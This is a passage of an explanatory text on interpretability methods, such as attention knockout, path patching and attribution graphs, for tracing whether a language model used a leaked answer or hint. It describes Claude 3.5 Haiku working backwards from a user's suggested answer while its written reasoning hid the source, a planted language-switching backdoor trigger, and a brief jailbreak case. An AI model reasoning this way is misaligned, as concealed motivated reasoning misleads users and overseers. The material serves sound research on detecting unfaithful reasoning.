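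$$a_r = \text{softmax}(s_r + M_r), \qquad M_{rc} = -\infty \ \text{ for every blocked position } c$$

Here $s_r$ contains one head's scores at the reading position $r$, and $M_r$ is zero for every earlier position that stays visible. A score of minus infinity gives a weight of exactly zero, so the softmax divides the head's attention among the remaining positions. If a head puts 0.60 of its attention on the metadata, 0.30 on the question and 0.10 on the first token, blocking the metadata raises the question's weight to 0.75 and the first token's to 0.25.

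Geva and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 unfinished statements per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", keeping only those that the model completed correctly. They blocked attention from the last position to the subject ("Beats Music") in a window of neighbouring layers, nine for GPT-2 and five for GPT-J, and moved the window through the model. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35% to 45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to take in the relation ("is owned by") before the subject.

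For a leaked answer, a researcher can choose how much to block:

| What the researcher blocks from reading the passage | What a change in the answer shows |
|---|---|
| Every later position, in all layers and heads | The answer depended on the passage |
| The answer position, in all layers and heads | The answer position's direct reading mattered |
| The answer position, in a few layers | Direct reading at that depth mattered |
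| Later positions, in a few heads | Those heads carried some of the influence |

The broadest block is nearly the same test as deleting the passage, because attention is the only channel between positions in a standard transformer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues relied on this when they hid tokens from every head to train AT2. Unlike deletion, blocking keeps later tokens in their original positions. But like deletion, it can miss that the model used the passage if the model could have reached the same answer without it. Narrower blocks are more useful for finding where the information travelled.

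### Relay tokens

A narrow block can have little effect because the information takes another route. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues, 2026) reports an example in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The test used 250 yes/no items in which the question followed the image. Blocking the answer position from reading the question in all 36 layers lowered accuracy only from 0.588 to 0.532.

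They attribute the small drop to the tokens between the question and the answer, which acted as relay tokens. These tokens had already attended to the question, and the answer position could still attend to them.

The drop may also be larger than it looks. If guessing would score 0.5 on this measure, the model started only 0.088 above chance, and the block removed nearly two thirds of that. The direct route, rather than the relays, would then have carried most of the question's useful influence. The uncertainty is large, though, with a 95% interval for the drop of 0.020 to 0.096.

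Blocking a direct path can mislead, as prompts that put the question before the image show more clearly. Blocking the answer position from the question raised accuracy by only 0.004. Yet Abhinandan and colleagues found that placing the question first changed the vectors at the image positions, so some of the question's content had reached them. Blocking the answer position from the image lowered accuracy by 0.096. When the researchers widened the block to the whole stretch after the question, the loss grew to 0.204, as expected if neighbouring tokens had also been relaying the image.

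An investigator can compare two blocks to estimate how much of a leaked answer's influence travels through relays. Suppose the model gives the leaked answer, C, a probability of 0.85 normally, 0.80 when only the answer position is blocked from reading the metadata, and 0.20 when every position after the metadata is blocked. Most of the influence then travels through relays. To find them, the investigator could stop one suspected token at a time from reading the metadata. Blocking the answer position from reading that token would be less informative, because it would also remove other information the token carries, such as a summary of the question. If the model reasons before answering, the block must also cover the reasoning tokens, because they can carry the leaked letter.

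### The layers that read a hidden trigger

Researchers can use patching to find the layers at which a model reads a passage. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) did this with Gaperon-8B in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. The model's developers had planted a harmless trigger during training, a three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) that makes the model switch from English to French 98.9% of the time.

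Kulumba and colleagues ran each prompt once with the trigger intact and once with noise in place of its tokens. They then repeated the noisy run, restoring the intact vector at the last position after one chosen layer. They measured $D$, the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English ones, and calculated how much of the difference came back:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{noisy}}}{D_{\text{intact}} - D_{\text{noisy}}}$$

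In the earliest layers, restoring the last position had little effect because the trigger's information had not yet arrived there. Recovery rose steeply over layers 3 to 7 of 32, so the information reaches the last position in those layers.

No single head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for only 20% to 25%. These small effects were still specific to the trigger. When the researchers put its nine tokens in a random order, all 128 heads they tested had effects close to zero.

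Through many of the later layers, probes trained to recognise French classified the model's state as English, although the trigger's signal was still present. Only the last layer turned that signal into a strong preference for French words. A probe for the leaked letter could likewise miss the letter's influence at a layer where it takes another form. The evidence that the signal persisted is weaker than the evidence about where it entered, because corrupting the last position removed the switch to French but also damaged the model's other abilities. The trigger was also at the end of the prompt, so its information had to travel only a few tokens. Information from a leaked answer hundreds of tokens earlier could take a longer route.

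A passage's effect can change direction with depth. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, blocked the worked examples in a prompt within five-layer windows of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Blocking them in early layers made the target answer more likely, but blocking them after about layer 13 made it less likely. A researcher who blocked only a few early layers would have concluded that the examples hindered the model. They tested one selected prompt and call the result exploratory.

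### Patching one path

Knockout removes everything a head reads from the metadata, including the fact that a tag is present, but path patching can isolate the effect of the leaked letter. Wang, Variengien and colleagues devised path patching in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) to find the heads responsible for the "Mary and John" task in GPT-2 Small.

Suppose an investigator suspects that a head at the separator (the sender) reads the leaked letter, and a head at the answer position (the receiver) reads the separator. Testing this route requires two prompts that differ only in the letter given in the metadata, C in one and B in the other.

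1. Run the B prompt and store the sender's output.
2. Run the C prompt and store the output of every head.
3. Run the C prompt again, but let the receiver take in the sender's output from the B run. Hold the other heads at their values from step 2, and record what the receiver now produces.
4. Run the C prompt once more with the receiver's output replaced by the recorded one. Let the later layers respond normally, and measure how far the answer shifts from C towards B.

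The shift is easiest to measure as a change in $D = \log p(\text{B}) - \log p(\text{C})$, divided by the difference between the two unpatched prompts:

$$\text{share} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{C}}}{D_{\text{B}} - D_{\text{C}}}$$

If the C prompt gives C a probability of 0.85 and B a probability of 0.05, $D_{\text{C}}$ is −2.83. Suppose the B prompt gives 2.83 and the patched run gives −0.71. The share is then 2.12/5.66, or 37%. C would still be about twice as likely as B, so a test based only on the final letter would miss a considerable influence.

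The investigator can also send the signal only into the receiver's query. This can show whether the metadata determined where a head attended, for example by directing it to option C in the question. Wang and colleagues found a comparable arrangement in GPT-2 Small, where three heads copy "Mary" to the output and four others influence those heads' queries. When the researchers replaced the signal from the four, the copying heads attended more to "John".

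*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extends the method to any set of routes and relates it to path-specific effects, a concept from causal statistics. It also reverses the test by leaving the routes that supposedly matter unchanged and feeding every other route the signal from the comparison prompt. If the unchanged routes are enough, the output should barely change.

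A plausible explanation can do badly on this test. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues examined how two heads in a small two-layer model help continue a repeated phrase. The standard explanation is that one head marks each token with the token before it, and later heads use that mark to find and copy the continuation. On the researchers' scale, an explanation scores 0% if it does no better than assuming the two heads don't matter, and 100% if it reproduces the model's loss on every example. The standard explanation scored 28.2%. Adding more routes, including some for a head that also repeated earlier words regardless of the phrase, raised the score to 73.5%. A plausible explanation of how metadata reached an answer might be just as incomplete.

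### When other heads compensate

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three heads that copy "Mary" in GPT-2 Small, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, though they had expected the model to fail. Eight other heads, most of which had contributed little before, took over. Because of this effect, which researchers call self-repair, a small change after blocking a path is poor evidence that the model wasn't using it.

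Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured the same effect in new tests. Removing the three heads lowered the margin between the names by 0.28, from 2.57. Removing the eight backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. They also proved that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component in an intact model, however one scores each component. They therefore removed the known heads first, then looked for heads whose removal had become more damaging. This method ranked a known backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model.

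*The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that layers compensate for one another even in models trained without dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a model during training. Dropout, which Wang and colleagues suspected of producing the backups, therefore can't be the whole explanation. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) found such self-repair in several model families on ordinary text. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the missing head's contribution. The paper attributed perhaps 30% of it to the final normalisation step, which rescales the residual stream vector. Removing a head often shortens this vector, and the rescaling then amplifies what remains.

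Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) offer a different account in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They studied true-or-false judgements in four models and found components that constantly push against the main signal. When the main signal weakens, these components push back less, which looks like compensation. Of the 81 components they tested, 52 behaved this way and 16 pushed in the same direction as the main signal. They chose the 81 because they write words related to truth, so the ratio may not hold elsewhere. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked.

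On either account, an investigator shouldn't test suspected heads only one at a time. *Solution or Skeleton?* (2026) reports that patching 19 heads together in each of three coding models had 1.00 to 1.53 times the summed effect of patching them individually. Blocking every head from attending to the passage is a useful starting point because it includes any backup heads, though a backup could still derive the answer from the question.

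For a leaked answer, the investigator also wants to know about that last possibility. Suppose the metadata adds 3 to option C's lead over the next option and the model's own solution adds 2, for a lead of 5. If the investigator deletes the metadata, other heads respond and the solution's contribution grows to 4.5. The lead falls by only 0.5, which correctly shows that the model hardly needed the leak. If the investigator instead removes the metadata's signal and freezes every other contribution at its original value, the lead falls by 3. This larger drop estimates what the leak contributed in the recorded run, which deletion doesn't measure.

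Gong and colleagues made a similar comparison in GPT-2 Small. When they removed the three main heads and froze the original outputs of the backup heads they had found, the margin fell sharply. However, the frozen run is artificial because it combines internal values that would never occur together in an ordinary run.

### Results that come from the intervention

Any cut or patch can disturb the model in ways unrelated to the passage. After a knockout, the head shifts its attention to the remaining tokens and copies more from them. In the earlier example, the question's weight rose from 0.30 to 0.75, so a changed answer might reflect the extra weight on the question. Such side effects can be large. In Liu's retrieval test, blocking attention to long neutral filler cut a small model's accuracy to about half. Blocking one line of metadata is probably much less disruptive than blocking thousands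 of tokens. With path patching, no passage is missing, because both prompts contain the metadata.

Setting a component's output to zero has similar problems. Rushing and Nanda found a head in Pythia-160M, a small language model, that supported the correct token, yet setting the head's output to zero could raise that token's score. The head was in the last attention layer, so only normalisation could have caused the increase.

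Ahmad and colleagues put such interventions on a common scale. On it, +1 is a component's original value, −1 is its value on the opposite prompt, and 0 is the midpoint, where the signal favours neither. For a component with original value $a$ and opposite value $a'$, inserting the value $v$ gives a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 when the metadata gives C and 2 when it gives B. Setting it to zero gives a dose of 2 × (3 − 0)/(2 − 4) = −3, which would make the neuron signal B far more strongly than the B prompt does, instead of removing the information. Inserting 3 would remove the difference between the letters, and inserting 2 in the C prompt would replace the signal for C with the signal for B.

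Patching can also mislead because the inserted value may not match the rest of the run. Kulumba and colleagues inserted the intact output of one feed-forward block at a time into noisy runs, and patching blocks in the middle layers appeared to reduce the preference for French by 5% to 20%. They regard this as an artefact, since each value came from a run with different surrounding activations.

As with information flow routes, the comparison prompt affects which components seem to matter. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small continues "The organization estimates that [N]-", where N is a number. The model normally wrote another number 88.1% of the time. Adding noise to the number in one head's input lowered this to 82.5%, but replacing it with the signal from a different number left the rate at 88.0%. They suggest that the head helps the model recognise that there is a number,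 but not which one.

Comparing prompts with and without metadata will also pick out heads that detect tags or respond to an unusual format. Comparing B with C avoids this, but it would miss any effect the tag's mere presence has on the answer, such as making the model treat the question as a test.

A harder objection is that a patch can activate a route that was idle in the original run. Suppose a head produces output only when the leaked letter differs from the model's own solution. In the original run, the metadata contains C and the model's solution is also C, so the head contributes nothing. If the investigator patches in the signal for B, the two letters differ and the head pushes the answer towards B. The experiment shows that the route can transmit a leaked letter, but not that it did so in the original run.

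One reply is to also patch in a neutral signal, from a prompt where a meaningless character replaces the leaked letter. If C's lead falls while the other routes stay frozen, the original route was contributing to it. If the lead changes only when B is patched in, the better explanation is that the route was idle and responds to conflict. The neutral prompt has to be reasonably ordinary, or the model may respond to the odd character.

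Patches optimised for effect need particular caution. *Solution or Skeleton?* found that some learned one-dimensional patches had a larger effect than transferring the complete signal. With the patch limited to differences that occurred in real runs, a single direction recovered only 26% to 83% of the gap, depending on the model and task. The paper treats the results from learned patches as upper bounds.

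### Controls

The best check for side effects is to block an equal amount of attention somewhere that shouldn't matter. Khan, P and Shaik (2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, did this with Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that chooses between options, each with a name and a description. They moved the names onto the wrong descriptions and counted how often the model chose the option with the right name but the wrong description. Laya reads its decision from a marker token beside each option, so they blocked the markers from attending to different parts of the input. The table shows results for a fine-tuned version of Laya, with error rates from two sets of questions that were not used to choose which layers to block.

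| What the markers could not read | Followed the misplaced name | Correct with original names |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing blocked | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Own name, layers 14–17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
| Own name, all 28 layers | 1.9% | 90.6% |
| Own description, layers 14–17 | 90.6% | 88.4% |
| Question, layers 14–17 | 75.0% | 90.9% |
| Other options, layers 14–17 | 71.9% | 90.3% |

Blocking the name in four layers removed most of the errors, while blocking the question or the other options in the same layers had almost no effect. The model also remained accurate with the original names. General damage or redistributed attention is therefore unlikely to explain the result. Patching supported the same conclusion, since restoring the markers' original vectors repaired little of the damage before layer 13 but most of it from layer 16 onwards, by which point the markers had read the names.

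Khan and colleagues also compared attention with the effects of their interventions. The attention that a group of layers gave to the names predicted fairly well how much blocking it would matter (rank correlation 0.73), but an individual head's attention to the names was almost uncorrelated with the effect of removing that head (0.01). They had written down numerical predictions beforehand, and 9 of the 12 they could score were wrong, including the depth at which the model reads the names. Laya is an encoder that reads in both directions and writes no text, so the layer numbers won't carry over to a chatbot, but the experimental design could.

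A control can also match the type of text more closely. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, asked models to choose between two people for a role connected with a cultural item, such as a talk on feng shui, with "either" as a third option. They measured how much more readily a model picked a person when one of the two belonged to the related culture. In two or three heads per model, they then blocked the tokens for that person's identity from attending to the item. The effect fell by 9% to 23% across eight models. Blocking the unrelated person's identity tokens in the same heads raised the effect by 5% to 6% in the four instruction-tuned models. None of 400 random sets of heads, 100 for each of those four models, weakened the effect as much as the chosen ones. The chosen heads contributed to the effect, but at least three quarters of it survived, so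 they were only part of the mechanism.

Patching random attention heads sometimes has a surprisingly large effect. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) studies cues such as a suggested answer, which is similar to a leaked one. It distinguishes "readers", heads whose attention most often peaks on the cued letter, from "writers", heads that affect the answer but mostly attend elsewhere. In Gemma-2-2b, replacing the output of three early readers with their output from a run without the cue reversed 17 of the 76 answers that the cue had changed. Doing the same with three random heads from the same range of layers reversed 10. With the writers frozen, the random heads reversed only 3, so much of their effect had also passed through the writers. The 17 reversals are therefore not good evidence of a special route from the readers to the writers, since chance could plausibly explain the readers' advantage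 over random heads.

Patching needs a control that tests whether the content of the inserted signal matters. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses a control patch from a second prompt that follows the same rule but has different tokens. In that paper, the main patch had to outperform both this control and patches to random heads. For the leaked answer, the second prompt could word the metadata differently but still give C. Patching from it would change the signal but not the letter, so any shift towards B would be a side effect.

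Choosing heads and testing them on the same examples can exaggerate their importance, because some will have ranked highly by luck. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) has this weakness in its patching experiment, which ranked heads and measured their effects on the same 30 texts. Its knockout experiment avoids the problem by choosing the heads that attend most to a block of the prompt, regardless of their effect, and compares them with the average of five random sets. For its patches, *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) tested all 1,152 heads on one set of examples, chose how many to use on a second, and ran the final test once on a third. It also repeated every blocking experiment on matched random heads or a neighbouring token.

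To test a single suspicious answer, an investigator could use other questions with planted leaks to choose which heads and layers to intervene on, then apply the same intervention to the disputed answer. This would keep the investigator from searching through hundreds of heads for one that happens to support the accusation. But it assumes that the model handles the disputed question the same way as the others, which the test can't guarantee.

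### Knockout in Mamba models

Mamba models have no softmax attention. Each layer carries information forward in a recurrent state that it updates token by token, so there are no attention scores to set to minus infinity. Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, adapted the method by using an equivalent way to write the layer's calculation. In the first version, Mamba-1, the influence of an earlier token $j$ on a later token $i$ is

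$$M_{ij} = Q_i\, H_{ij}\, K_j$$

$K_j$ determines what token $j$ writes into the state, $H_{ij}$ how much of it remains at token $i$, and $Q_i$ what token $i$ reads out. The researchers set $M_{ij}$ to zero for the pairs they wanted to disconnect. They did the same in Mamba-2, which has a matrix that resembles attention more directly. Without a softmax, the other entries don't change, so this version avoids the problem of redistributed attention. An earlier variant by Sharma and colleagues was coarser, because it blocked a token from all later tokens at once.

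Endy and colleagues tested the models on 672 facts that every model got right. In both GPT-2 and the Mamba models, blocking information flow from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. The other words mattered in early layers in GPT-2 but only in later layers in the Mamba models.

Stopping the last token from using its own input in the final nine layers of Mamba-1 raised the probability of the correct answer to nearly 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained, but it shows that blocking a path can greatly inflate the probability a model assigns to an answer.

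In models that combine recurrent layers with ordinary attention, a researcher would have to block both kinds of layer to isolate a leaked answer.

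## A concealed hint traced through one model

Knockout and patching test a route the researcher has already chosen. An attribution graph helps find candidate routes by tracing the contributions to one output token back through the model to the prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, March 2025) uses such graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, and one of its cases involves a hint.

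The problem required Claude 3.5 Haiku to multiply cos(23423) by 5. The user said they had worked it out by hand and got 4. According to *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the research, the user also asked the model to double-check. The model can't compute this cosine directly, and it had no calculator. It still wrote out a calculation that gave 0.8 for the cosine, which leads to 4.

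In radians, the cosine is about 0.755, and five times that is about 3.78, so the written value was close enough to look like slightly careless arithmetic. The hint was visible in the user's message, but the reasoning concealed where the 0.8 had come from.

### What an attribution graph contains

Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore train a substitute for the model's feed-forward layers. The substitute is made of artificial neurons called features, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each feature represents something recognisable, such as the number 4 or the model preparing to produce a word beginning with 8. Researchers label a feature by looking at texts that activate it. The substitute for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features.

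The substitute is imperfect. For a smaller, 18-layer model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on about half of a varied set of prompts. To study one prompt, the researchers add error terms that make the substitute's output exactly match the original's. Nobody can interpret these error terms or trace what produced them. The researchers also copy the attention weights from the original run and hold them fixed.

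Once the attention weights are fixed, the direct contribution of feature $s$ to a later feature $t$ is a simple product:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is how active the first feature is, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the strength of the connection, including the effect of any attention heads that carry the signal between positions. The contributions to a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that represents "4 divided by 5 is 0.8" receives 1.2 from features for the 4 in the user's hint, 0.5 from features for the 5 and 0.3 from error terms. Its total input is 2.0, and 60% of that comes from the hint.

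These contributions are the edges of the graph. Even a short prompt can produce millions of them, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential parts. Their default setting cuts the number of features and other nodes about tenfold, and the graph then explains about 20% less of the behaviour. They then group similar features by hand to make the diagram readable.

The graph is a hypothesis about the real model, because the substitute could reach the same output by different means. Ameisen and colleagues tested how well influence in the graph predicts the effect of switching off a feature in the real model. For the effect of one feature on another, the rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same changes in the substitute and the real model. One layer later, the two had responded in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew considerably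 over further layers, so short routes in a graph are more trustworthy than long ones.

### The same digit by different routes

Lindsey and colleagues compared three runs:

| Problem | Suggested answer | Written steps | Route in the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| cos(23423) | 4 | A calculation with 0.8 as a step | From the 4 and the 5 to 0.8 |
| Square root of 0.64 | Yes | A calculation with 0.8 as a step | From the square root of 64 to 8 |
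| cos(23423) | None | A claim to have used a calculator | No calculation visible |

In the first run, features for the user's answer, 4, and for the number 5 feed into features for dividing by 5, which lead to features for saying 8. The 5 comes partly from the problem and partly from the model's own phrase "Multiplying this by 5". The model worked backwards from the user's answer, choosing an intermediate value that would produce it. Lindsey and colleagues call this motivated reasoning.

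The square-root problem led to the same digit, but its graph traces the digit to an actual computation of the square root of 64. Both chains of thought contain a plausible calculation, so a reader could tell that the cosine step was suspicious only by knowing that the model can't do it.

In the run without a suggested answer, the model seems to have guessed. Lindsey and colleagues call this "bullshitting", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for making something up without caring whether it is true. They acknowledge that the graph may have missed some computation, since a model could know that cosines of random angles tend to be close to 1 or −1. About 41% of random angles have a cosine above 0.8 or below −0.8, although those values cover only a fifth of the possible range. A model that knew this could guess better than chance, so a better-than-chance guess would not prove that it had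 calculated anything.

### Inhibition and changed hints

To test whether Claude 3.5 Haiku worked backwards, Lindsey and colleagues inhibited the features along the route in the real model. Inhibiting the features for "say 8" and "4 / 5 → 0.8" made a response beginning with 8 less likely. Inhibiting the features for 4, 5 or dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8.

Inhibiting a group of features also reduced the activity of the groups after it, as the graph predicted. The procedure partly guarantees this agreement, which makes it weaker evidence for the graph. Lindsey and colleagues choose a layer and hold everything before it at the values that the intervention directly implies, so up to that layer the direct effects on other features must agree with the graph. They therefore treat changes in the model's output as the most important validation.

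Even the changes in output need careful interpretation. The researchers describe inhibition as clamping a feature to a negative multiple of its original value, which does more than remove its contribution. Ahmad and colleagues' dose scale illustrates how an intervention that overshoots can exaggerate how much a component mattered. The number 23423 also contains a 4, so suppressing features for the number 4 shows that the response depended on them, but not which 4 in the prompt had activated them.

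In the remaining experiment, Lindsey and colleagues changed the answer that the user suggested and let the model respond again. On the cosine problem, the chain of thought consistently ended at whatever answer the user had suggested. On the square-root problem, the model always gave 8 as the square root of 64 and finished with the correct answer, although its chain of thought sometimes included second-guessing.

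The strongest evidence that the model relied on the hint comes from ordinary runs of the real model, without a substitute model, feature labels or artificial internal values. Only the user's suggestion changed between runs, and the answer changed with it. Coincidence could explain one match, because a random angle has a cosine between 0.8 and 0.9 about 6% of the time, but it doesn't explain well why the model matched each of a series of different suggestions. A real calculation can't explain the series either, because the cosine of 23423 doesn't depend on what the user says.

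Anyone able to prompt the model could have changed the hint and found that the answer depends on it, but that doesn't show how the model reached the suggested answer. It could have guessed a cosine first and then fudged the multiplication. The graph and the inhibition experiments support a more specific account, in which the model divided the suggested answer by 5 before it wrote 0.8.

The simple test also worked unusually well on the cosine problem because the model could not find the answer on its own. The square-root run is closer to the harder case, in which the leaked answer is correct and the model can solve the question alone. In that case, deleting or changing the leak may not show whether the model used it.

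A graph of the original run can help here because it can contain positive evidence that the model took the square root. This is a better argument for attribution graphs than the cosine case, though it rests on a single problem. It would still be difficult to conclude that the hint played no part, because the graph would have to be complete enough to reveal any route from the hint.

### How far one case goes

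Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which they describe as proof that certain mechanisms exist in certain contexts, without claiming that the mechanisms are common. They also call the cosine example somewhat artificial.

The researchers had a clear guess about the result before they examined these prompts, which could have influenced how they labelled and grouped the features. They reduced that risk by fixing the labels and groups before they measured the effects of the interventions. They also point out that an auditor may have no such guess. An auditor with a suspicious answer and a prompt full of documents would face a much larger search.

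Error terms can hide important parts of the graph. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, a user asked for malware using scrambled spelling, and nearly everything in the graph at the scrambled words was an error term. The researchers could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal. An oddly formatted block of leaked metadata might cause a similar problem.

A graph also normally leaves out inactive features. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer. These are active by default, but evidence of a known answer suppresses them. A user's suggestion might work partly by suppressing these features, making the model less inclined to say that it can't compute the cosine. An ordinary graph of the cosine run wouldn't show this effect because it would leave out the suppressed features.

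It also takes a person a few hours to understand the graph for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025). Outsiders can't build one for Claude 3.5 Haiku, but Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report that researchers at Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind have replicated and extended the general method.

Lindsey and colleagues suggested looking for internal signs of unfaithful reasoning that recur across prompts and could be used to classify it automatically. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) built a detector along these lines for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*. It traces a few informative tokens in each sentence of the reasoning and converts the resulting graphs into vectors. It then compares these with vectors from one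 of the model's middle layers, which represent the displayed reasoning. Training makes the distance between the two sets of vectors small for faithful reasoning and large for unfaithful reasoning.

The detector was right for 69% to 78% of the examples in four sets of questions, compared with 53% to 74% for a language model that judged the text. But the labels came from people who applied written criteria to the reasoning, not from planting a hint and measuring its effect, so a high score means that the run resembles those that annotators considered unfaithful. The detector also transferred poorly to and from algebra problems, where in most tests its F1 score was less than half of what it achieved after training on the target set. Shen and colleagues have therefore not yet found the general signature needed for a case like the cosine problem.

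### Why the model attended to the hint

The cosine graph contains a route from the user's 4 to the model's 0.8, but it doesn't explain why any attention head read the 4, because the researchers fixed the attention weights in advance. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that features related to sycophancy or to the use of hints may have directed the attention, but they had no evidence for this.

Another of their experiments shows how much an analysis can miss when it holds attention fixed. A user tricked Claude 3.5 Haiku into spelling out "bomb" and starting to give instructions, and the model refused only when it began a new sentence. The researchers switched off the features that mark a new sentence. With the attention weights frozen, the model mostly dropped the word "However" and refused directly. When the attention weights were allowed to respond, it kept complying. The features therefore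 acted mainly by changing attention, an effect the graph could not show.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, addressed this gap in July 2025 with query-key attribution. A head's score for a pair of positions, before the softmax, depends on the residual stream at both. If each residual stream is roughly a sum of features, the score splits into contributions from pairs of features:

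$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK}\, g_n + \text{bias and error terms}$$

The reading position $q$ has features with directions $f_m$ and activations $a_m$. The position it reads from, $k$, has features with directions $g_n$ and activations $b_n$. $W_{QK}$ combines the head's query and key matrices. The researchers also calculate how much each head contributed to each edge of the graph. An investigator can then identify which heads carried an edge and which pairs of features led each head to attend where it did.

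In the cosine run, the most important pair might combine "a value is needed here" at the reading position with "the user's own answer" at the 4. Suppose this pair contributes 4 to a total score of 6, and the only competing position has a score of 5. The 4 gets 73% of the head's attention, but would get 5% without the pair. If the competing score were 0, the 4 would still get 88% without the pair. A pair's importance therefore depends on the scores of other positions. Kamath and colleagues can calculate those scores too, but they still have to search by hand for the ones that matter.

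Kamath and colleagues' closest case to a leaked answer is a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The earlier kind of graph showed only that Claude 3.5 Haiku answered B because of information at option B. Using query-key attribution, they found heads that attend to whichever option has "correct answer" features, particularly when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. They tested this by suppressing those features on B and adding them to a wrong option.

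To find out whether a leaked answer had activated those features, an investigator would have to trace how they arose, which the method could not fully do. The features seemed to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but error terms hid the contributions from other tokens, and any leak in the prompt would have had its influence through those contributions.

Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, approach the problem without training a set of features. When a head attends from one token to another, Franco and Crovella look for the smallest set of earlier components, and the smallest part of the residual stream they wrote to, without which the attention would not have happened. They call this attention-causal communication. To find it, they split the head's query-key matrix into separate channels by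 singular value decomposition:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^\top$$

Each channel pairs a direction $u_k$ at the reading position with a direction $v_k$ at the position being read, and has a strength $\sigma_k$. A few channels usually account for most of a head's preference for a particular token. The method traces the signals in these channels back to the components that wrote them, using only one run of the model.

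The first version replaced the softmax with a simpler measure, the score of the chosen token minus the average score of the others. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, use the actual attention weight in an improved version called ACC++. It works in four steps:

1. Choose a head and the two tokens that it connects.
2. Split the residual stream at each token into the outputs of earlier components.
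3. Treat each component's output along each channel as a separate candidate signal.
4. Rank the candidates by their contribution to the attention weight, then remove them in that order until the weight falls below a threshold.

The procedure then repeats for the earlier heads that produced those signals. On the "Mary and John" task in Gemma-2 2B, the average graph had 215 edges, down from 7,086 under the first version. Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe each signal and tested whether the description fitted the texts that activated the signal better than it fitted random ones. Descriptions passed this test for 63% of signals in GPT-2 Small, but only 31% in Gemma-2 2B, the largest of the three models tested.

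Here "causal" means only that removing the signals would make the head stop attending to the token, according to a calculation on the values of the recorded run. The answer might not change. ACC++ also doesn't trace what caused a feed-forward layer to write a signal. If such a layer in Claude 3.5 Haiku had marked the user's 4 as an answer to aim for, the trace would identify the layer but not what led it to mark the 4.

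This published work does not apply either method to a concealed hint. Kamath and colleagues studied repeated names, antonyms, multiple-choice questions and simple true-or-false statements. Franco and colleagues tested ACC++ on names, years and pronouns, and on a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas.

The cosine and square-root prompts would make a good test, since both contain a suggested answer and the model follows it only on the cosine. An investigator could find the heads that attend to the suggestion in each run, compare the features or signals that directed them there, and then remove those signals to see whether the model stops following the suggestion. Comparing the heads alone might not be enough, because the same head can respond to different signals. Franco and colleagues found that one head in GPT-2 Small helps select the right name whether that name comes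 first or second in the sentence, but receives markedly different signals in the two cases.

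## Hints that act through the written reasoning

In the cosine problem, the user's suggested answer shaped the reasoning before it shaped the final answer. Once Claude 3.5 Haiku had written 0.8 as the value of the cosine, it could get 4 by multiplying 0.8 by 5, without attending to the user's suggestion again. A leaked answer can work the same way over a much longer stretch of text. It influences an early sentence, later sentences build on that one, and by the end the model can get the final answer from the reasoning alone.

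Hints that act through the written reasoning complicate internal tests of a reasoning model. If the answer position gives the hint almost no attention, the model may have ignored the hint, or the hint may have already determined the reasoning. Attention knockout at the answer position could leave the answer unchanged in both cases.

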